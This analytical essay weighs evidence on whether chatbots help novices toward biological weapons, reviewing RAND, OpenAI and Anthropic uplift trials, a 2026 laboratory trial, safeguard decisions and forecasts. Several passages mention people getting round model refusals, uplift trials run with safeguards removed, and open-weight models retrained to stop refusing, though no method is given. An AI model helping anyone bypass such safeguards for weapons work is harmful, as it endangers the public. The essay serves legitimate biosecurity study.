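Members of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation involved in the Llama-2 hackathon, agree with Brent and McKelvey that an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues argue that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Universities teach these skills to many students, so a barrier that stops a novice may do little to stop a biology graduate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also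 thinks trained biologists would have less to learn, although she expects they might still need years.

### What history can show about chatbots

The record of past programmes is strong evidence that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Amodei argued in 2023 that models could enable many more people to carry out attacks by supplying missing knowledge. The interviews show that an attack can require much more than that knowledge, but they don't show how much of the gap a chatbot could close.

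The Soviet facility, whose staff had experienced teachers, needed only about a quarter as long as the Americans, who had none. The programmes differed in too many other ways for teaching to explain the whole gap, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought the Soviet scientists would have taken much longer without their teachers. If a chatbot could do part of a teacher's job, it might shorten the work considerably. But the Soviet teachers worked in person with leading virologists, and the learning still took years.

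Comparisons with the past can also make chatbots look more useful than they are. Aum Shinrikyo worked before web search was widely available, so a similar group today would find information more easily even without a chatbot.

Earlier technologies are an imperfect guide too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalled that people made similar predictions about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that scientists were still learning how to use it ten years later. George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that AI doesn't overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create new problems that require new expertise. But a chatbot, unlike a laboratory machine, can give advice about those problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites her book on the importance of expertise and suggests, from tests on computers, that models may be lowering that barrier. But *Why didn't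 LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, found that models had often given wrong advice in a laboratory trial, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back.

In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said she couldn't rule out AI ever helping to produce a biological weapon, and she wanted analysts to ask how much it would help a particular user. The interviewer suggested an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell a beginner whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement. Researchers can't tell from past weapons programmes whether she is right, but they could find out by giving beginners such an assistant and a dish of harmless cells.

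## Experiments that compared people with and without AI

The first two comparisons were RAND's, which used attack plans, and OpenAI's, which used written answers. Anthropic reported small planning trials in 2025. In February 2026, researchers published results from a study that asked 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work.

### RAND's attack plans

RAND first described its experiment in an October 2023 interim report. The report included worrying excerpts from chatbots' answers, but RAND didn't publish the comparison between teams until January 2024.

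Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers. Each team played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe or a terrorist group trying to destabilise a region. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot available in summer 2023, one using LLM A and the other LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

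Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. They then met for two days, discussed the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and scored the plans again. The viability score combined the biological and operational ratings.

| Average score | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
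| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot had an average viability score of 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that these chatbots did not turn poor plans into excellent ones, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the 12 published scores runs from about 1.2 points lower with a chatbot to 0.8 points higher. The plans scored between 1.98 and 5.11, so a gain of 0.8 would have been a noticeable improvement.

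No plan was good enough to use, whether or not the people writing it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could help with, but acknowledged that they had not measured how far the task exceeded the models' abilities.

Refusals make that conclusion less certain. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B was more willing, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. A member of one team with LLM A said the model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. The experiment tested chatbots with their safeguards in place, so a team with an unrestricted model might have done better.

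Casagrande's early report that chatbots improved operational planning held up for only one of the two chatbots tested. Teams with LLM A did better on operations than the internet-only teams in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. Teams with LLM B did better in one scenario, tied in one and did worse in two.

Mouton and colleagues gave chatbots to three extra teams. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so these scores can't show whether the chatbots helped.

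The third extra team was skilled at getting around the chatbot's refusals and had the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the usual discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's good biology score to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the chatbot. They thought who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

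### OpenAI's written questions

OpenAI tested the 50 biologists and 50 students individually, and 25 people in each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five questions, each about a different stage of making and using a biological weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and based them on different organisms and processes so that nobody would learn a complete method.

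| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called the benefit of using GPT-4 "at most a mild uplift". It found no evidence that people who had it worked faster, gave more original answers or found the questions easier.

A gain of 0.88 points is hard to translate into a level of risk. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

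The gain in completeness is even harder to interpret, because part of it may reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found. Chatbots write long answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. The students also spent time trying to get around the safeguards. The experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

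### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI's statement that none of the gains was significant depends on a statistical correction for multiple comparisons. The study had five measures, five questions and two groups of people, which allows 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level by luck.

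OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold would be 0.1%. None of OpenAI's results were statistically significant after the correction.

However, OpenAI added in a footnote that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. "This difference" presumably means the biologists' gain, which was the larger one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the study "deeply worrisome" in the title of a February 2024 response, which the newsletter Generative AI for Curious People cites.

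There is a reasonable case against the correction. Total accuracy is an obvious main measure, because a wrong answer is of little use however complete or original it is. The 50 comparisons also overlap, since people who answer accurately tend to answer completely, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for overlapping comparisons. OpenAI itself pointed out that such corrections are meant to prevent false alarms, while in safety testing a missed danger may do more harm.

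The case for the correction is that researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the results can often find one that passes. Choosing total accuracy as the main measure before the experiment would have avoided the problem, but OpenAI's report does not name one.

The correction raises the strength of evidence needed before OpenAI calls the gain significant, but the gain itself remains 0.88 points. With 25 people in each group, a true difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) for even an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correcting for 50 comparisons raises this to about 1.1. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so its result is better described as a possible small gain than as no gain.

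### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic later ran several trials of the kind it had listed as future research in July 2023, with the internet as the baseline.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes the trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

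The institute listed no comparable trial by the other six developers, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The list presumably covers only recent models, since it omits the GPT-4 experiment OpenAI had run the year before.

Anthropic covered the trial in a section of the Claude Opus 4 system card. In a separate post, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, "received much higher scores" and that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures than those of the internet-only group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found a notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

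These results are more worrying than RAND's, although both experiments used written plans. Better models may explain the difference, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, tested different people and used different marking criteria. Measuring the effect of better models would require running the same trial with an old model and a new one, both without safeguards.

The groups were also very small. With nine people in each, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. A gap detected in such a small trial may well be real, but its size is uncertain, because one unusually able participant can shift a nine-person average considerably.

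### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems that they could solve at a computer. Some problems were multiple-choice questions and others required programming. The longest allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

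The paper reports an accuracy of about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, which is about three and a half times as high. It describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported figure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares published in September 2026, repeats the claim of "4.16 times more accurate".

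Three and a half times is still a large gain. On a set of practical virology questions, AI raised novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices who could work longer may have had an advantage.

One exception was a long virology exercise, on which people with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the exercise, and they suggest that this removed the need to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's benefit in such tasks comes from finding the right source. However, the result is weak evidence because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this exercise, and some models refused to help.

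The study has other limits. Only ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they switched between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These problems could change the size of the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use the tools as well as they could have. The models' safeguards seem to have done little to stop the novices, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around these restrictions.

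### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described their trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

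From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. For each task, the researchers gave them a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. Participants had to work out a method and choose the materials, and they could try as often as they liked.

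The tasks represented steps scientists use to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants did these as separate exercises rather than making one virus from start to finish.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release in August. The developers had switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

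Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began, which avoided the problem OpenAI had with choosing among many comparisons. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The table below converts the published percentages and ratios into numbers of people. The p-values come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

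| Task | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 59 | 63 | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells | 42 | 53 | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 0.29 |
| **Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus)** | **5** | **4** | **0.76** |

The AI group did better on every task except assembling DNA, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The internet group also did much better at this task than the researchers had expected, since they had thought its dependence on tacit knowledge would make it hard.

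Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025). This was one of four secondary measures, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered each task a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for four measures would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the result would no longer be significant.

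AI seems to have helped people get started and make partial progress. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Someone who has got most of the way may succeed with more time, but partial progress is weaker evidence than a completed task, since the last steps may be the ones that stop people.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA pieces and materials for the DNA assembly task, which is one reason they didn't help more. The AI group requested materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

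### Four successes against five

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group's success rate was therefore 21% lower (a ratio of 0.79). If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the trial would have seemed to show a 23% benefit from AI (a ratio of 1.23).

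Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, which is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Chance can easily hide a benefit in groups of this size. Suppose the true success rate for novices is 5% with only the internet and 7.5% with AI, so that AI makes success one and a half times as likely. On average, about four people would succeed without AI and six with it. But in 31% of such trials, the AI group would have no more successes than the internet group, so a result like four successes with AI and five without would not be unusual.

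The difference would have had to be much larger to pass the 5% test. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13. Twelve would not have been enough, even though the AI group's success rate would have been 2.4 times as high.

Statisticians call this problem low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance was about 73% if AI tripled the odds.

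The trial's planners had assumed that many more people would succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which would have meant about nine people without AI and 21 with it. The sample would have been large enough if the planners had been right, but the tasks were harder than they expected.

Only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, even with a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. This is good evidence that most novices would struggle under these conditions, with or without AI. Because so few people succeeded, the comparison between the groups is less certain than that finding. The result also doesn't show how many would succeed with more time.

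Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one in the main result only by coincidence, because the two intervals describe different things.

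If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a typical task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28 would complete it with AI. At the ends of the interval, the number would be 15 or 52. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps novices at all. This is suggestive, but it leaves about a one in seven chance that AI makes no difference or hinders them. A very large benefit is also unlikely, at least for the people, AI models and conditions in this trial.

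The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It also assumes that the tasks have enough in common that success at one is evidence about the others.

The model's estimate of the effect on the three-task core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would give 2.9, but that isn't a sound estimate because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another, and the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA.

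A larger trial could narrow the range, but it would be expensive because successes are rare. Researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold rise in the success rate, from 6.6% to 9.3%. They would need only about 160 per group to detect a gain as large as the one seen in growing cells, because success at that task was common. Giving fewer people more time might therefore be cheaper than recruiting thousands for another eight-week trial, if the extra time let many more of them finish.

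### Planning, information and laboratory work

| Study | People compared | AI used | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two chatbots from summer 2023, with refusals | Attack plan, up to 80 hours per person | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists and 50 students | GPT-4, without refusals for biologists | Five written answers, up to five hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
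| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4, without safeguards | Acquisition plan, up to two days | Much higher scores |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Several models from 2025 | Problems at a computer, up to 13 hours | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models from mid-2025, without safety classifiers | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% without AI |

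Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of these effects directly, because the studies measured different things. A point on RAND's scale has no fixed relation to a correct quiz answer or a dish of living cells.

The two studies of novices published in 2026 are still worth comparing because both used models from about the same time. AI greatly improved novices' answers at a computer but had a much smaller effect, if any, in the laboratory, and differences between the models are unlikely to explain most of that gap. However, the participants differed, and the computer problems were not written versions of the laboratory tasks. A trial that gave the same people a written test and a laboratory task on the same subject would show more clearly where the benefit disappears.

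One likely reason for the gap is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which the computer problems did not. The models' mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong choice of material can waste days, than on a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer loses one mark.

The age of the models limits all these results. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, and OpenAI's version of GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. Hong and colleagues warned that their estimate might not apply to newer models or to models connected to specialised biology tools. In three tests that Chan and colleagues describe, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions written by an OpenAI model. If such robots became easy to get and use, manual skill might matter less than it did in the trial. The robot tests did not measure what a novice could achieve with the equipment.

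Refusals probably made the chatbots less useful to RAND's teams and OpenAI's students, so those results may underestimate what the models could do. Anthropic removed the safeguards from its model, so its trial is better evidence of the model's abilities than of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Short training may also have hidden some of the benefit. RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction to chatbots, and Hong and colleagues gave a four-hour course. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly better at growing cells. But better training might still have helped, because people who used the models more did not necessarily use them well.

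Like Crook in 2023, Chan and colleagues think people with some training may gain more from AI than beginners do. OpenAI's experiment can't settle this, because its biologists used a less restricted model than its students did. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, so their trial can't show how much AI would help a biologist working with an unfamiliar organism.

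## What was known when the forecast fell due

Amodei's forecast of two to three years fell due between July 2025 and July 2026. In his written testimony, he had warned of a substantial risk that models without appropriate safeguards would by then fill every gap in an attacker's knowledge. When the period ended, the best models contained much of the knowledge he had described as missing, but they still made mistakes. Nobody had shown that these models enabled more people to carry out a biological attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on their models, but anyone could download capable open-weight models.

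### Tests of expert knowledge

Question-and-answer tests provide the best support for the forecast. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and two other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington policy institute CSIS.

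SecureBio had designed the test to measure knowledge that people gain by working in a laboratory, and the result surprised its staff. Jasper Götting, one of its researchers, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold that many facts without the experience. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from scoring below the experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. The experts had answered questions in their own specialities, which should have favoured them.

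Open-weight models have improved too. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open-weight models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and finding faults in experiments. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.5% for Beam and 59.3% for Kimi K3, the best of the group. All 13 models beat the reference score of 33%, which is above the median for expert biologists who answered questions matched to their expertise.

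These percentages look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct ones and no others. If each question had six statements and the judgements were independent, someone who judged 83% of statements correctly would get about 33% of the questions right (0.83⁶), and someone who judged 89% correctly would get about 50%. The models' lead over the experts may therefore reflect a fairly small difference in knowledge.

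A test question also describes the failed experiment, whereas a novice in a laboratory would first have to notice the relevant details and know that they mattered. Reflection AI wrote that its scores did not show whether a model could complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments.

The forecast also required models to fill the gaps reliably. Even Kimi K3 made at least one wrong judgement on about four questions in ten, and a person who relied on it would not know which ones. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their newer models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. The models agreed too readily with the user, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. An expert might find a model reliable enough because he can correct its mistakes, which a beginner could not do.

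In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that by the end of 2023 models were clearly giving information on some steps that Google could not provide. He cited no experiment, and RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from models of that period. He could still be right, because a model can supply a few unusual facts without making people's plans measurably better.

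### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer can tighten safeguards without having found that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. The company wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its fuller report explained that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard because Opus 4 had done so much better than the previous model.

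| Date | Model | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections | Precautionary, with no finding that the model required them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as "High" in biology | Precautionary |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treats it as able to help with known weapons, but not new ones | The judgement about new weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models |
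| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same classification | Anthropic judged the risk no higher than for Mythos 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic finds that it reaches the threshold for known weapons, but not for new ones | A capability finding, not evidence of an attack |
| November 2026 | Beam | Reflection AI rates its biological risk "Limited" | A comparison with other open-weight models |

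Anthropic's policy requires the company to apply stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. The protections can therefore take effect because the company no longer has reassuring evidence, even if nobody has found evidence of harm. A low score on a virology test is a reason to think that a model can't help an attacker much. That reason disappears once the model outscores the experts, but the high score does not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

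The interval in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was so wide that a developer could truthfully say both that the trial did not demonstrate uplift and that it could not rule out a doubling. A smaller or less careful trial would have ruled out even less, so a developer with poor tests may have to say "cannot rule out" more often than one with good tests.

This makes sense as a rule for choosing safeguards, since the alternative is to wait for proof of danger, but it is a poor guide to whether the forecast came true. CSIS describes an earlier Anthropic planning trial in which a score of 80% would have meant that the model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, but the average was below 80%. A cautious company would prepare for the next model after seeing that employee's result, but one person's score is weak evidence of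 what most people could do.

OpenAI's statements are hard to tie to a date for a similar reason. In February 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Transformer reports that OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-5.2 that December. Models had improved rapidly in those ten months, so either they can stay near that threshold for a long time or the first warning was early.

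By June 2026, Anthropic had gone further than "cannot rule out". In the system card for Mythos 5 and its publicly released counterpart, *Claude Fable 5*, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Amodei's 2023 warning was mainly about people who lacked expert knowledge, and a well-resourced group can hire experts. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, was of limited benefit to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it acknowledged uncertainty.

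Outsiders still had trouble checking these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent review from September 2026, examined Anthropic's finding that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. The review noted how heavily the finding depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of had appeared in May, with an earlier model. Private exercises with hired specialists are harder for other researchers to repeat than automated tests they can access.

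### Whether more people could carry out an attack

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He did not say which areas, or what counted as success. Anthropic's published planning trials scored written plans, and a plan with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

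Hong and colleagues measured success directly, using leading models from the same summer. The interval around their estimate for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling. Amodei may have been thinking of tasks on which models help more, such as planning, but if so, his figure does not show that more people could complete the laboratory work.

Anthropic had run its own small trial in 2024. Eight people attempted laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the internet and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift and noted that everyone did surprisingly well. It suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might hold novices back less than many people thought. That is possible, but the procedures were fairly basic, and if everyone succeeds, AI has no room to improve the result. The larger trial had the opposite problem, since almost everyone failed its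 core tasks.

Amodei still placed part of the danger in the future. Six months before the forecast fell due, he wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, a month before the deadline, he described the threat to computer security as already real and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

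He accuses sceptics of retreating from one objection to another, first saying that everything was on Google and later that models offered only theoretical help. But the objections address different claims. A person can accept that models now provide more information than a search engine and still doubt that a novice could use it. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed in early 2026 worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

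### Whether safeguards were absent

The condition in Amodei's forecast did not hold for the leading closed models. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has used classifiers to block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with a weapon, rather than every one-off jailbreak or individual fact. Amodei wrote that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He feared that other companies would leave them out to save money, and nothing required a company to keep them.

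The condition came much closer to being true at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February 2025, Amodei said that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving dangerous biological information in Anthropic's tests. He was describing a competitor's product, but CSIS also reports that testers found DeepSeek's R1 model easier to trick into harmful answers than its Western rivals.

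Beam has more protection. In Reflection AI's own tests, which covered many kinds of harm besides biology, it refused or redirected an average of 88.9% of harmful requests. The company also filtered the training text, but it mainly described removing personal data and sexual content, and it left filters for particular harms to future models. It did not report removing the most dangerous virology papers, a step Soice and colleagues had proposed in 2023. The hackathon with Llama-2 showed that people who have a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, so Beam's refusals are less secure than those of a closed model.

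Reflection AI's "Limited" rating means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models, not that Beam can give only limited help. The rating is reasonable for this one release, since Beam came eighth out of 13 on the molecular biology test. But every new model could pass this comparison with the last few and still add to the gradual increase in the threat that the *International AI Safety Report* had warned about.

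In July 2026, an attacker could choose between a very capable closed model that might refuse to help and a somewhat weaker open-weight model whose refusals might be removable. The risk depended on which was more useful to him. Nobody had published a trial that gave novices an open-weight model with its refusals removed and compared their laboratory work with that of people who had only the internet.

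### From a test score to a yearly risk

Righetti used his six-part model to estimate a yearly risk from a hypothetical test result. He imagined a randomised trial, a more demanding test than any set of questions, in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also assumed that AI could help produce attack plans that an expert panel like RAND's would judge satisfactory.

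| Group | People | Could make a virus, before and after | Would try in a year, before and after | Combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% and 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged | 2 times |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% and 11% | 0.03 and 0.06 per million | 22 times |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% and 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 per million | 20 times |

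The trial would measure only the change from 1% to 11% among graduates. Righetti also assumed that twice as many of them would try once AI made the task easier, which turns an 11-fold increase into a 22-fold one. No laboratory experiment can test that assumption. His estimate of the total risk rises only about sevenfold because trained biologists account for much of the original risk, and he expected AI to help them much less.

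The remaining assumptions are about what happens after someone makes a virus. Righetti gave an attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic (range 10% to 40%) and put the likely number of deaths at 2.5 million (range 100,000 to 10 million). With these figures, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many years, nearly all of which would have no such attack. He valued the increase at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

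Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, while Righetti's rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen his report, so their estimates were not independent of his.

The result from Hong and colleagues fell well short of what Righetti imagined. A 95% interval calculated from their published counts runs from a success rate about ten percentage points lower with AI to one seven points higher, so a ten-point gain looks unlikely for those models in those conditions. Their trial is only a rough substitute for his, because most participants were undergraduates, they had eight weeks, and they did the main steps as separate exercises. The researchers' central estimate for a typical task was that AI raised success 1.42-fold.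 If the same were true for graduates, Righetti's 1% would become 1.4% rather than 11%.

### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. If a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

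Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested o3 in April 2025, it already matched the top team. This result does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate of the risk had become 1.5%.

A later survey suggests otherwise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had passed that test, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the later one questioned different people and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But experts asked to imagine a distant achievement may assume that it would bring many other advances. When it arrives early and little else changes, they may decide that the test mattered less than they had thought.

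The median also doesn't show how widely the 77 disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much.

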